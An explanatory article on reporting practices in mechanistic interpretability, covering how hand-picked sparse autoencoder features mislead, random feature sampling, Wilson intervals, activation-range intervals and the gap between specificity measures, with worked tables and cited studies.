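# Reporting interpretability results without curated examples: random feature samples, blind ratings, activation ranges and feature databases

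## How selected examples mislead

Mechanistic interpretability researchers study how neural networks work internally by breaking a trained network into components and trying to work out what each one does. Their papers usually show a component, print a few texts on which it is strongly active, and name the concept those texts share. Even when every detail is correct, these examples can mislead readers about the network because someone chose which component and texts to show. Reporting practices meant to correct for this include random sampling, blind rating and publishing complete feature databases.

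### One feature and its display

The smallest component that researchers examine is usually the neuron, one coordinate of a network layer's output. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and every neuron takes a value, called its activation, on each token. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that activates on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text, so a researcher can infer very little from the fact that it is active.

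Their remedy was a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large learned set. Each direction is a feature, and the whole set is a dictionary. If x is the list of neuron activations on one token, the SAE approximates it as

x ≈ b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + …

where b is a constant, d₁ is the direction of the first feature and f₁(x) is that feature's activation. On any one token nearly all the f values are zero. The layer had 512 neurons, and the dictionary that the authors studied most closely had 4,096 features.

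Feature A/1/3450 in that dictionary activates on Arabic script. Its page in the public interface shows snippets of text with the active tokens highlighted, the tokens that the feature makes more or less likely to come next, and how switching the feature off changes the model's predictions. Most papers have room for much less, so they print the top-activating examples, which are the 10 or 20 inputs with the highest activation.

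Arabic has its own blocks of characters in Unicode, so Bricken and colleagues could check the feature by computer across a large body of text. Arabic script accounts for 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. The second figure measures specificity, or how often the named concept is present when the feature is active. Specificity ranges from 25% where the feature is barely active to 98% where the activation is above 5. Sensitivity is how often the feature is active when the concept is present. The feature does not activate on the common prefix "al-", where a different Arabic-script feature activates instead. A reader who saw only the 20 strongest examples would almost certainly see only Arabic, and would not learn that the feature is much less specific at weak activations or that it misses this prefix.

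### Which features, and which inputs

A display like this depends on two choices, which features to show and which inputs to show for each, and correcting one does not fix the other.

The choice of inputs caused a dispute over probably the best-known feature. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial Anthropic model, and found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. They illustrated it with five snippets from its top 20 inputs, and all five name the bridge. They also reported weaker activations on other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. In *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critic on the forum LessWrong pointed out that Anthropic's own automated scoring rated the median text on which the feature is active as "irrelevant" to the bridge, and compared the feature's name to calling water "the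 drowning liquid". One reply was that strong activations deserve more weight, since removing the weak ones does less damage to the model's predictions. That is a fair point about importance, but it doesn't make the name a good description of what the feature usually activates on.

A feature's top examples are a poor guide to it because they cover so little of its activity. A feature that is active on one token in 10,000 will be active 10,000 times in a text collection of 100 million tokens. The top twenty examples are the most extreme 0.2% of those activations.

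The choice of text collection can also mislead. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) reports that neurons in BERT, an older language model, can appear to encode one simple concept when they encode something far more complex. The paper attributes this partly to common text collections covering only a narrow range of the English sentences people could write. Even if a researcher picked such a neuron at random, the examples that activate it most strongly would still mislead.

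In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) examined publicly available SAEs for Llama 3.1, an open model. One feature had the automatically written label "references to coffee". It also activated on "coffin", apparently because its real trigger is the token "coff", but examples chosen only from texts about coffee shops would have supported the label. When the researchers suppressed the feature and asked the model to complete a sentence about a funeral, it used words like "casket" instead of "coffin".

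Activating examples, however they are selected, cannot show how often a feature fails to activate on text where it should. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write new texts resembling a feature's activating examples, then counted how often the feature activated on them. Among 1,347 features with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 (about 6%) activated on half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. The activating examples of these features look as tidy as those of the others. Human raters who did not know where each text came from judged 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a feature indistinguishable from its real examples. They judged 83% of the real examples the same way, so poor imitations do not explain the failures.

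The choice of which features to show can also mislead, and is harder for a reader to detect. Ronge and colleagues also tested a second coffee feature, from an earlier layer of the same model. It activated on coffee in English, German and Japanese, its activation rose steadily as the test sentences became more closely related to coffee, and strengthening it made the model name coffee as its favourite drink. A paper that showed only this feature would leave the opposite impression of the same family of SAEs from one that showed only the "coffin" feature, though both would be accurate.

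The same caution applies to critics. Ronge and colleagues acknowledge that they lacked the resources to be representative, so the failures they report are selected examples too. They argue that a few easily found failures are already cause for concern in safety-critical settings. That seems right, but it is an argument about reliability and doesn't show how common the failures are.

Sampling features at random prevents researchers from picking only favorable features. Showing inputs from the whole activation range, from just above zero to the feature's maximum, prevents them from picking only favorable inputs. A public browser that covers every feature lets readers choose both for themselves. Someone still has to judge whether a feature is clear, and that person may hope for a particular answer. Blind ratings, tests with a correct answer and controls are meant to limit this bias.

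### Existence and the typical feature

Selected examples can still be useful, depending on the claim. One good example can prove that interpretable features exist, but no number of hand-picked examples can prove that the typical feature is interpretable, because that is a claim about a proportion.

Bricken and colleagues keep the two apart. They call their case studies an "existence proof", and for each feature they try to establish five things:

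- The feature has high specificity for the concept.
- It has high sensitivity.
- It has an appropriate effect on the model's output.
- It does not correspond to any single neuron.
- A similar feature appears in another model.

The Arabic feature does well on most of this, apart from the gaps in sensitivity already described. Only one neuron had any Arabic script among its top 20 examples, and it appeared in just one of them. A second model, trained from a different random starting point, had a feature whose activations correlated at 0.91 with those of the Arabic feature.

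An existence claim needs this much testing because, among thousands of candidate features, many will appear to match any given target by chance. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) describes this as a multiple testing problem. If a feature with no real connection to a concept has a 1% chance of passing some test for it, about 41 out of 4,096 such features will pass. The researcher therefore needs further evidence that was not used in the search. Effects on the model's output are useful here because the SAE is not trained on them.

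Bricken and colleagues warn that the features in their case studies are "cherry-picked to be easier to analyze". They chose concepts that a computer can recognise, such as Arabic letters or DNA sequences, whereas it would be hard to write a simple rule that recognises text about fantasy games. Features with sharply defined concepts can be tested most strictly, so a paper's most rigorous case studies may cover its least typical features.

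*Towards Monosemanticity* devotes a separate section to the question "how interpretable are the rest of the features?" and answers it with evidence beyond its selected examples, including scores from a rater who did not know which units were features and which were neurons. Templeton and colleagues likewise present the Golden Gate Bridge feature and three others only to show that interpretable features exist, and state that the four are not meant to be representative. A reader who remembers the bridge feature but forgets the caveat mistakes a claim that such features exist for a claim about the typical feature.

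### What eight perfect examples are worth

Selected examples don't show what proportion of a dictionary's features are clear, meaning that a careful rater would find one concept that fits. If 2% of the features in a dictionary of 4,096 are clear, there are about 82 clear features, enough to fill a paper's space for eight examples ten times over. If 80% are clear, there are about 3,277 to choose from, but the eight printed examples would look the same.

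Random drawing changes this completely. If each feature has a probability p of being clear, the probability that eight random features are all clear is p⁸. (This treats the draws as independent, which makes no practical difference in a dictionary of this size.)

| Share of features that are clear | Clear features available | Chance that eight selected examples can all be clear | Chance that eight random features are all clear |
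|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 82 | certain | about 3 in 10¹⁴ |
| 10% | 410 | certain | 1 in 100 million |
| 50% | 2,048 | certain | 0.004 |
| 80% | 3,277 | certain | 0.17 |

Drawing eight features at random and finding all eight clear is more than six trillion times as likely if 80% of features are clear as it is if 2% are. Eight clear examples selected by an author are equally likely at both rates, provided the author can find them, so they don't help distinguish the two rates. They show only that at least eight of the 4,096 features, or 0.2%, are clear.

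Even in the 80% row, where most features are clear, a random sample of eight will include at least one unclear feature about five times in six. An author who samples honestly will therefore usually have at least one failure to print, and a flawless panel of eight is a reason to ask how the author chose it. If only 2% of features are clear, a random sample of eight will contain no clear features about 85% of the time.

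Larger dictionaries make the problem worse. The largest SAE that Templeton and colleagues trained had about 34 million features. Roughly 65% of these were dead, meaning they activated on none of the inputs in a large test set, which leaves nearly 12 million live ones. If only one live feature in a million were clear, there would still be about 12 clear features, enough to fill a panel of eight. The examples alone could not rule out a rate that low, though nobody suggests that the real rate is anywhere near it.

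Low rates do occur in practice, at least for neurons. In OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, researchers used GPT-4 to write and score explanations for all 307,200 neurons of an earlier model, GPT-2. More than 1,000 neurons had explanations that scored at least 0.8. A paper could present many good examples from this group, even though it is only about 0.3% of the neurons. The researchers reported that the "vast majority" of the explanations scored poorly. The share is still small under a looser standard. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports that 5,203 neurons, or about 1.7%, had short explanations that captured more than half of the variance in activation.

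These figures are an imperfect measure of how many neurons are interpretable. GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than people did, so some low-scoring neurons may have a simple meaning that it missed. However, a score of 0.8 mostly reflects a neuron's strongest activations, which make the neuron look more interpretable than it is. But the OpenAI researchers scored every neuron, so a reader can see the thousand successes alongside the roughly 300,000 neurons that scored lower.

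### The practices in order

A study that sets out to report how interpretable its features are can still print selected examples, as long as it labels them as selected. For the claim about the typical feature, it would apply the practices in roughly this order:

1. State the population, for instance all live features in one dictionary, and draw a random sample from it.
2. Draw controls, such as neurons, random directions or features from a network with random weights.
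3. For every sampled unit, feature or control, collect inputs from the whole activation range.
4. Mix the units together and have people rate them without knowing which model, method or layer each came from.
5. Add a test with a correct answer, such as telling texts on which the unit is active from texts on which it is not.
6. Report the interpretability rate, the share of rated units that meet the stated standard, for the features and the controls alike.
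7. Publish every feature in a browser, including the ones nobody could interpret, so that readers can draw a sample of their own.

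## Drawing a random sample of features

A claim about the typical feature needs a sample that the authors did not pick themselves. Drawing one is technically easy, since every feature in an SAE has an index number and a computer can pick numbers at random. It is harder to decide in advance which features are eligible and to publish every feature drawn.

### The procedure

A researcher who wants a random sample would take these steps:

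1. Name the population. If a paper trained SAEs on several layers, "our features" is ambiguous, whereas "the live features of the layer 5 SAE" is not.
2. State each exclusion and the number of features it removes.
3. Fix the sample size, the random seed and the rating standard before looking at any features.
4. Draw the sample and save the list of index numbers.
5. Rate every feature on the list and publish them all with their ratings, including the ones that nobody could interpret.

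The seed is the number that starts a random number generator. Running the same code with the same seed on the same list of eligible features always produces the same sample. If a paper publishes the code, seed and list, readers can repeat the draw and check that the features shown are the ones drawn.

The rating standard should include how long a rater may spend on each feature, because more time raises the share of features judged interpretable. Bricken and colleagues found that some features made sense only after a closer look. Three features in their 4,096-feature dictionary activate on base64, a way of writing computer data as a string of characters. One responds mainly to letters and another mainly to digits, but the third had no obvious rule until the researchers noticed that it responds to base64 strings that decode into ordinary text. A rater with two minutes per feature would probably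 have recorded it as a failure. Investigating failures for longer is fine, but giving extra time only to failures can only raise the rate. It is cleaner to report the rate at the original time limit, then say how many of the failures made sense later.

### Exclusions and denominators

Dead features have no activating examples for a rater to look at, so it is reasonable to leave them out of the draw. Researchers may also leave out features that activate so rarely that a rater would see only a few examples. Bricken and colleagues, for example, omitted what they call "ultralow density" features when they traced how features split between dictionaries of different sizes. After either exclusion, the resulting percentage describes only the features that were left in the draw.

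Suppose that 168 of the 4,096 features in a dictionary are dead and another 292 are almost never active. Excluding both groups leaves 3,636. If 70% of these are interpretable, that is about 2,545 features, or 62% of the whole dictionary. Nobody rated the 292 rare features, so the true share could be as high as 69% if all of them are interpretable. Readers can work out both limits only if the paper gives the total, dead and rare feature counts along with the 70%.

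The gap grows with the number of dead features. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs of three sizes, and the share of dead features rose steeply with size. The last two columns of this table are illustrative, calculated as if 70% of the live features in each SAE were interpretable.

| Features in the SAE | Dead | Live | Interpretable, if 70% of live features are | Share of the whole dictionary |
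|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 million | 2% | 1.03 million | 0.72 million | 68.6% |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 1.9 million | 45.5% |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 11.7 million | 8.2 million | 24.5% |

From the smallest SAE to the largest, the interpretable share of the dictionary falls by almost two-thirds, while the number of interpretable features rises more than tenfold. Someone deciding whether to trust the features active on a text needs the interpretable share of live features, since dead features never activate. Comparing how efficiently two training methods use their features requires the share of the whole dictionary.

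Whether a feature counts as dead also depends on how much text the researchers tested. Templeton and colleagues used 10 million tokens. A feature active on an average of one token in 10 million has about a 37% chance of never activating in a sample that size, so some of their dead features are probably just rare. The label means little when the test set is very small. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on Pythia-70M, a small open model, and report that between 12% and 45% of the features in each SAE were active at least once in a batch of 512 tokens. A feature active on one token in every thousand would be absent from such a batch about 60% of the time, so a larger test would show a much higher share of features to be live. A paper should therefore give the size of its test set with its count of dead features.

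### Uniform, weighted and stratified draws

A uniform draw gives every eligible feature the same chance of being picked. It estimates the share of eligible features that are interpretable, so it is the natural choice for a claim about the typical feature.

However, some features activate far more often than others. Researchers can weight the draw by firing rate, so that a feature's chance of being picked is proportional to how often it activates. This is the same as picking a random activation from a large body of text and looking up its feature. The fraction of interpretable features in such a sample estimates how likely an activation in ordinary text is to come from an interpretable feature. Researchers who enter a prompt and browse the features active on it get roughly this kind of sample.

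A stratified draw sorts the features into groups by firing rate and takes a set number from each. This shows whether rare and common features differ, and ensures that the sample includes features from even the smallest group.

The three methods can give very different answers. Take an invented dictionary of 4,000 live features in which the common features are the hardest to interpret:

| Group | Features | How often each is active | Share interpretable | Share of all activations |
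|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 3,000 | 1 token in 100,000 | 90% | 1% |
| Medium | 900 | 1 token in 1,000 | 70% | 31% |
| Common | 100 | 1 token in 50 | 30% | 68% |

A large uniform sample would show that 84% of features are interpretable, because three-quarters of the features are rare and most of those are clear. A large sample weighted by firing rate would give 43%, because the 100 common features account for two-thirds of all activations. Both figures are correct, but a stratified sample with equal numbers from each group would give a raw average of 63%, which doesn't describe the dictionary or its activity. To recover the 84%, the researcher has to weight each group's rate by its number of features.

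A uniform sample of 30 features from this dictionary would contain no common features about 47% of the time. An author who wants to report on common features should therefore stratify the sample or draw a much larger one.

### How much 30 features can show

If raters find 24 of 30 random features interpretable, the best estimate for the population is 80%, but another 30 features would probably give a slightly different count. A confidence interval is the range of population rates that fit the result reasonably well. For a percentage like this one, the Wilson interval is a good choice. Let p̂ be the share in the sample, n the sample size and z = 1.96, the standard value for 95% confidence. The interval contains every population rate p for which

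|p̂ − p| ≤ z·√(p(1 − p)/n)

The square root is the standard error, a measure of how far a sample's share typically lies from the true rate. Squaring both sides and solving for p gives the two ends of the interval:

[ p̂ + z²/2n ± z·√( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

For 24 of 30, p̂ is 0.8. The first two terms add up to 0.864, the term after the ± sign is 0.157 and the divisor is 1.128. The interval therefore runs from (0.864 − 0.157)/1.128 = 0.627 to (0.864 + 0.157)/1.128 = 0.905, or about 63% to 90%.

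| Interpretable features in the sample | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|
| 8 of 8 | 68% to 100% |
| 24 of 30 | 63% to 90% |
| 80 of 100 | 71% to 87% |
| 240 of 300 | 75% to 84% |

Halving the width of the interval requires sampling roughly four times as many features. The size of the dictionary hardly matters, so a random sample of 30 features is about as informative for a dictionary of 12 million features as for one of 4,000.

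A simpler formula, p̂ ± z·√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), is common but inaccurate near 0% and 100%. If all 30 features in a sample are interpretable, it gives an interval from 100% to 100%, which shows no sampling uncertainty. The Wilson interval runs from 89% to 100%.

In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on attention layers, the parts of a language model that move information between tokens. They report results for 14 SAEs from three models, including one for each of the 12 layers of GPT-2 Small. For each SAE, two authors together inspected 30 random live features. They looked at each feature's 20 top-activating examples, some random examples with weaker activations and the feature's effects on the model's output. They set a fairly high bar for judging a feature interpretable, such as a clear pattern in all 20 top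 examples and throughout the weaker ones.

In GPT-2 Small, the interpretability rate averaged 80%, ranging from 60% in layer 8 to 97% in layers 0, 2 and 4. Kissane and colleagues give a confidence interval for every SAE, using the Clopper–Pearson method, which produces slightly wider intervals than Wilson's. For a rate of 80%, the interval is 61% to 92%.

They say that most live features are interpretable in all cases. That is true of the samples, but for three of the 14 SAEs the interval extends below 50%. These are the SAEs for layers 8 and 11 of GPT-2 Small and for the one layer they studied in Gemma-2B, a larger model. The gap between 97% in layer 2 and 60% in layer 8 is too large to be due to chance, but chance could easily produce the six-feature gap between layer 5, at 80%, and layer 8. They warn that the samples are small.

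The average across layers is much more certain than the rate for any one layer. The percentages for GPT-2 Small correspond to 288 interpretable features out of 360. If every layer counts equally, the Wilson interval for the average is about 76% to 84%.

All these rates exclude dead features, defined here as features that never activated in 100,000 inputs. We can estimate how much this matters for one SAE, which was trained on the two-layer model GELU-2L and had roughly 16,000 features. Of these, 586 seemed to be involved in continuing repeated text. They reportedly made up 5% of the live features, which implies that about 12,000 were live. The reported rate of 83% would therefore fall to about 60% if the denominator were the whole dictionary.

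A confidence interval accounts for sampling error but not for raters' mistakes. If raters wrongly pass one unclear feature in five, a true rate of 75% will look like 80%, and a larger sample will only narrow the interval around 80%. Kissane and colleagues expect mistakes in both directions, since raters may see a pattern in a polysemantic feature or miss an abstract pattern.

### What random sampling changes

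Marks and colleagues compared random features and neurons in Pythia-70M with ones from two circuits by asking people to rate their interpretability from 0 to 100. A circuit is the set of components that most affect a particular behaviour of the model. The researchers found each circuit by estimating how much the model's output would change if they altered each unit's activation.

The behaviour behind one circuit was choosing a verb that agrees with its subject across an intervening clause, as in "The athlete that the managers like does". The other circuit belonged to a classifier that uses Pythia-70M to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. For each behaviour, the raters saw the 30 features and the 30 neurons with the largest estimated effects. The average ratings were:

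| How the units were chosen | Features | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 52.8 | 32.6 |
| Largest effects on verb agreement | 62.3 | 30.2 |
| Largest effects on the biography classifier | 81.5 | 36.0 |

A reader who saw only the features from the biography circuit would greatly overestimate how interpretable these SAEs are. However, the researchers chose those 30 features by ranking them on a calculated effect, not by looking for good examples. The selected features matter more than 30 random ones to anyone who wants to know how the classifier works. Their rating of 81.5 is evidence about the features that drive this classifier, while 52.8 is evidence about the SAEs' features in general.

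The researchers still chose which behaviours to study. Biographies are full of pronouns, names and job titles, and many features in the biography circuit detect gendered pronouns or names, which are easy for a rater to recognise. The verb agreement features scored almost 20 points lower. Some of that gap may come from the raters, because Marks and colleagues noticed that the raters often described features by subject matter and ignored grammar. Marks and colleagues call the raters crowdworkers, though they recruited machine learning researchers from a Slack channel for people interested in AI safety, and they expect that ratings from the general public would vary more.

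Choosing neurons by their effect on the model's output barely changed their ratings, so a large effect doesn't by itself make a unit easier to interpret.

Hand-picking made much less difference in an experiment on image recognition. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) compared nine hand-picked units with 36 random ones from Inception V1, a network that classifies photographs. They took most of the hand-picked units from an earlier paper that had presented those units as particularly interpretable, and chose the rest themselves. They stratified the random sample, drawing one unit from each of the four branches in each of nine layers.

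Ten participants saw reference images that activated a unit very strongly or very weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. They were right 92% of the time when the reference images were photographs and 82% of the time when they were synthetic images generated to produce extreme activations, compared with 50% for guessing. They did slightly better on the hand-picked units, but the difference was not statistically significant for photographs (p = 0.59) or synthetic images (p = 0.18). If hand-picking had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one for photographs 59% of the time. When both kinds of image were analyzed together, the difference was small but statistically significant (p = 0.035).

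This is evidence that the earlier paper's hand-picked units were not badly misleading, at least on this test, and weaker evidence that hand-picking is harmless in general. A test with ten participants and nine hand-picked units could easily miss a moderate effect, and participants were right so often with photographs that there was little room to improve. All the hand-picked units came from the same branch of their layers, so the comparison mixes the effect of hand-picking with any difference between branches. The test may also be too easy, because the two new photographs came from opposite ends of the activation range. Borowski and colleagues write that they were often surprised when participants chose correctly, so a right answer doesn't show that the participant had worked out what the unit responds to.

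Borowski and colleagues also publish results for each unit, including the failures. With each of the two kinds of reference image, only four of the ten participants chose correctly on the hardest unit, and both of these units came from the random sample. Their example of an easy unit, which every participant got right with both kinds of image, was one of the nine hand-picked units.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* uses random samples to compare features with neurons in general, which a single chosen example like the Golden Gate Bridge feature can't do. Templeton and colleagues inspected 50 random features and 50 random neurons by hand and judged the neurons significantly less interpretable, since they typically activated in several unrelated contexts. They then had another Anthropic model, Claude 3 Opus, write explanations of 100 random features and 100 random neurons and use each explanation to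 predict activations on held-out text. The features scored significantly higher on average. In a separate comparison, random features were also more specific than random neurons.

These results are good evidence that the typical feature is clearer than the typical neuron. They don't show what share of features are interpretable, because Templeton and colleagues present the scores as plots and set no standard for counting a feature as interpretable. Features could have a higher average score than neurons whether 40% or 90% of the features were interpretable.

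### How a claimed random sample can fail

Without a published seed, readers have to trust that the features were randomly selected. Even a published seed is not enough if the author chose it after looking at the results. Suppose 60% of the features in a dictionary are clear. A random sample of ten will contain nine or more clear features about 5% of the time. An author who tries 20 seeds has a 61% chance of finding at least one sample that good, and anyone who runs the code with that seed will get the same unrepresentative sample.

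Authors may redraw a sample in good faith. They might draw ten features, find that four respond to punctuation, and decide that the sample is unrepresentative. It is better to keep those ten and draw more, or to stratify from the start. To guard against the suspicion of redrawing, authors can post the random seed publicly before they rate anything, or take it from a source outside their control, such as the result of a lottery on a date announced in advance.

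Replacing individual features biases the results as much as redrawing the whole sample. If 60% of features are clear and the author replaces each unclear one with a new random feature, the expected share of clear features in the sample rises to 84% after one round (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.6). Raters can do this unintentionally, for example by skipping to the next feature when one seems to have too few examples. A written rule for such cases, with a count of how often the raters used it, would let readers see the effect.

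A random sample can come from a narrower population than readers assume, such as only features with high automated scores or only features that already had labels. This is fine if the authors explain the restriction. Tian and colleagues, for example, counted sensitivity failures only among high-scoring features, which suits a study of hidden faults. If authors don't mention the restriction, readers will apply the result to the whole dictionary. The same problem arises when authors rate 30 random features and print ten of them without explaining how they chose the ten.

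A reader without the random seed can still judge whether features were drawn at random by counting the panels in which every feature looks interpretable. One such panel could easily be luck, but if a paper reports that 80% of features are interpretable, three panels of ten random features would all contain only interpretable features about once in 800 papers.

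## Showing inputs from the whole activation range

Drawing features at random doesn't help much if raters see only the top-activating examples of each one. Bricken and colleagues point out that many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic, as if they responded to a single concept, when judged only by those examples. Their own earlier work relied mostly on such examples, which they came to regard as a weakness. The remedy is to show inputs from every part of the activation range and to state how common each part is.

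### Why the strongest examples look cleaner

*Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) describes a neuron in ResNet-50, an image classifier, that responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. Suppose 1,000 photographs of snow give such a neuron activations between 6 and 10, while 10,000 photographs of dogs give it activations between 1 and 5. The top 20 photographs, and even the top 1,000, would all show snow, although about 91% of the photographs that activate the neuron show dogs.

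SAE features can behave similarly. Bricken and colleagues suggest that a learned direction may sit at a slight angle to the ideal one. If the angle is 10 degrees, and we ignore any constant that the SAE subtracts, an input containing the intended concept at strength 10 produces an activation of about 9.8. An unrelated concept of the same strength, lying in the direction of the tilt, produces about 1.7, so it appears only among the weak activations.

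Templeton and colleagues list several other possible reasons why weak activations fit a feature's description less well. Activation strength may represent the model's confidence that a concept is present. A feature may activate strongly on central examples and weakly on related ideas, as the Golden Gate Bridge feature seems to do with other San Francisco landmarks. Other features may interfere with it, or the researchers' description may be slightly wrong. The cause matters because a broader description could cover related ideas, but no description will explain activations caused by interference.

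### The procedure

To show the whole range, a researcher would do the following for each sampled feature:

1. Run the model over a large and varied text collection, and record every activation above zero with the text around it.
2. Cut the range from zero to the maximum into intervals, and count the activations in each.
3. Draw inputs at random from every interval, including the weakest.
4. Add inputs on which the feature is silent. Some should be random text, and some should contain the concept that the feature supposedly represents.
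5. Print each interval's boundaries and its share of all activations next to the examples.
6. Judge every interval against the same description of the feature.

Bricken and colleagues divided the activation range into 11 intervals of equal width. Their rater formed one hypothesis about each feature or neuron, then scored intervals separately against it. The work was slow, so he scored only 412 intervals across 162 features and neurons, about two and a half for each. Inputs from the stronger intervals fit the hypotheses better than inputs from the weaker ones.

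The shares in step 5 are easy to leave out. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* asks Anthropic to add them to its feature browser, with labels such as "Subsample Interval 2 (0.4% of activations)". Without these labels, a reader who sees the same number of examples from every interval may assume the intervals are equally common.

### Equal widths or equal counts

The range can be cut into intervals of equal width or into quantiles, which are groups containing equal numbers of activations. The choice makes a large difference because most features have many weak activations and few strong ones. Take an invented feature whose maximum activation is 1:

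| Activation | Share of all activations | Concept present |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 80% | 20% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 12% | 50% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 5% | 80% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 2% | 95% |
| 0.8 to 1 | 1% | 100% |

If the researcher divides the same activations into five quantiles, the lowest four fall entirely within the weakest interval, and the concept is present in an average of 20% of their inputs. The top quantile includes every activation above 0.2, and the concept is present in about 65% of its inputs.

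The number of inputs that contain the concept in a panel of 20 therefore depends heavily on how the researcher chooses them. If the feature is active often enough, its top 20 examples all contain the concept. Choosing four inputs from each equal-width interval would give about 14 with the concept, while choosing four from each quantile would give about six.

Equal-width intervals show how the feature's meaning changes with its strength. Quantiles show what it usually activates on, but they put nearly all the interesting variation into one group. A random draw of 20 activations has the same drawback, because 82% of such draws would contain nothing from the top interval. Using equal-width intervals and printing the share of activations in each is probably best for most papers, because readers can work out the typical case from the shares.

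However, the boundaries of equal-width intervals depend on the single strongest activation. If one outlier activated the invented feature at 2 instead of 1, the weakest of the five intervals would stretch to 0.4 and hold 92% of activations. The next two would hold 7% and 1%, the fourth would be empty, and the fifth would hold only the outlier. One extreme input barely changes quantiles, so a researcher can avoid this problem by setting the upper boundary at, say, the 99.9th percentile and showing the few activations above it separately.

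The number of inputs to draw from each interval depends on what the researcher wants to estimate. Suppose there is time to check 100 inputs for the invented feature. Taking 20 from each interval estimates the overall specificity with a 95% margin of about 14 percentage points, because only 20 inputs represent the weakest interval, which contains 80% of the activations. Taking 60 from the weakest interval and 10 from each of the others cuts the margin to about 9 points, which is as precise as a random draw of 100 activations, and still provides at least ten examples from every interval. With either split, the researcher has to weight each interval's result by its share of activations.

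### Four figures for one feature

The table above can yield at least four different figures for the feature's specificity. Let w be an interval's share of activations, m its midpoint and s the rate at which the concept is present in it. The midpoints are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9.

| Calculation | Specificity |
|---|---|
| s in the top interval only | 100% |
| Plain average of s over the five intervals | 345/5 = 69% |
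| Weighted by activation strength, Σwms / Σwm | 0.0763/0.164 = about 47% |
| Over all activations, Σws | 29% |

All four are correct, so a paper that reports "specificity" without saying which one it calculated has told its readers very little.

The 100% figure is relevant to steering, in which researchers set a feature to a high value to change what the model writes. Weak activations matter little there because researchers never use them. But steering often goes beyond the activation range. When Templeton and colleagues set the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its maximum, the model began to identify itself as the bridge. No natural input in their data activated the feature that strongly, so they could only learn its effect at that level by trying it.

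The average of 69% summarises how well the description fits the feature across its activation range. It is useful for comparing features whose ranges researchers have divided into intervals in the same way, but it isn't the rate at which anything occurs in text, because it gives the rarest interval the same weight as the most common one. The strength-weighted 47% better indicates how much of the feature's total contribution to the model comes from the named concept, provided that an activation twice as strong has twice the effect.

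For monitoring, the relevant figure is 29%. Someone who wants an alarm whenever a model is thinking about some dangerous subject needs to know how often the alarm will be right. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* makes this point about a feature for errors in computer code, which would cause too many false alarms if it shut a system down whenever it became active. Raising the threshold makes the alarms more accurate but lets more cases through. For the invented feature, the trade-off is:

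| Alarm sounds above | Alarms that are correct | Concept's activations that still sound the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 65% | 45% |
| 0.4 | 86% | 24% |
| 0.6 | 97% | 10% |
| 0.8 | 100% | 3% |

A threshold high enough to match the impression left by the top examples would miss about 97% of the cases where the feature is active. The figures in the last column are also too favorable, because they leave out cases where the concept is present but the feature doesn't activate.

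### Two real features

Even the weak activations of the Arabic-script feature in *Towards Monosemanticity* are far from random. The feature's specificity falls from 98% at strong activations to 25% at the weakest, but 25% is still about 190 times the share of Arabic script in the training text as a whole.

Bricken and colleagues also plotted the activations weighted by strength and found that most of the total came from Arabic text. To check whether the feature has the same function at different strengths, they switched it off. This made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters both where the feature had been strongly active and where it had been about half as active, though the effect was larger at the higher level.

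Another of their features, for DNA sequences, shows that a low score can come from a flaw in the test. All ten of the random examples with activations above 6 were DNA. At lower activations, their computer check often found no DNA, because it recognised only unbroken strings of the letters A, T, C and G. When they read a set of examples in which the feature and the check disagreed, all but two of those where the feature was active did indicate DNA, for instance a sequence written in groups of three letters separated by spaces. Researchers should therefore read some of the apparent failures before reporting a low figure for weak activations.

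Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate about 1,000 activations of the Golden Gate Bridge feature on a scale from 0 (the text is irrelevant to the description) to 3 (the description cleanly identifies the text). The strongest activations again all fitted the description well, but weaker ones were much less specific. According to the LessWrong critic, the name fits only when the activation is very high, which is the case for less than 10% of activations.

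The critic's figure is rough because it was estimated by eye from Anthropic's graph and depends on where "very high" begins. Text about another suspension bridge is a less serious mismatch than text about cookery, though neither justifies the feature's name. If Anthropic had printed the shares for each interval, readers would have had a count instead of an estimate. Anthropic did publish a random set of activations for each feature alongside the top examples, so a determined reader could have checked some of this.

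The specificity figures for the two features are not directly comparable, because one comes from a computer test for an alphabet and the other from a language model's judgement of relevance. But the Arabic feature's activations are usually on Arabic text, while the bridge feature's median activation is on text unrelated to the bridge. Their top 20 examples would not show this difference.

### Whether strong activations matter more

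Templeton and colleagues are not very worried about the weakest activations. They argue that the largest activations affect the model's behaviour most, and find it encouraging that these are also the most specific. Bricken and colleagues make the same argument. In their one-layer model, a feature's effect on the scores for the next token is almost proportional to its activation. They consider the claim plausible for larger models but have no conclusive argument for it.

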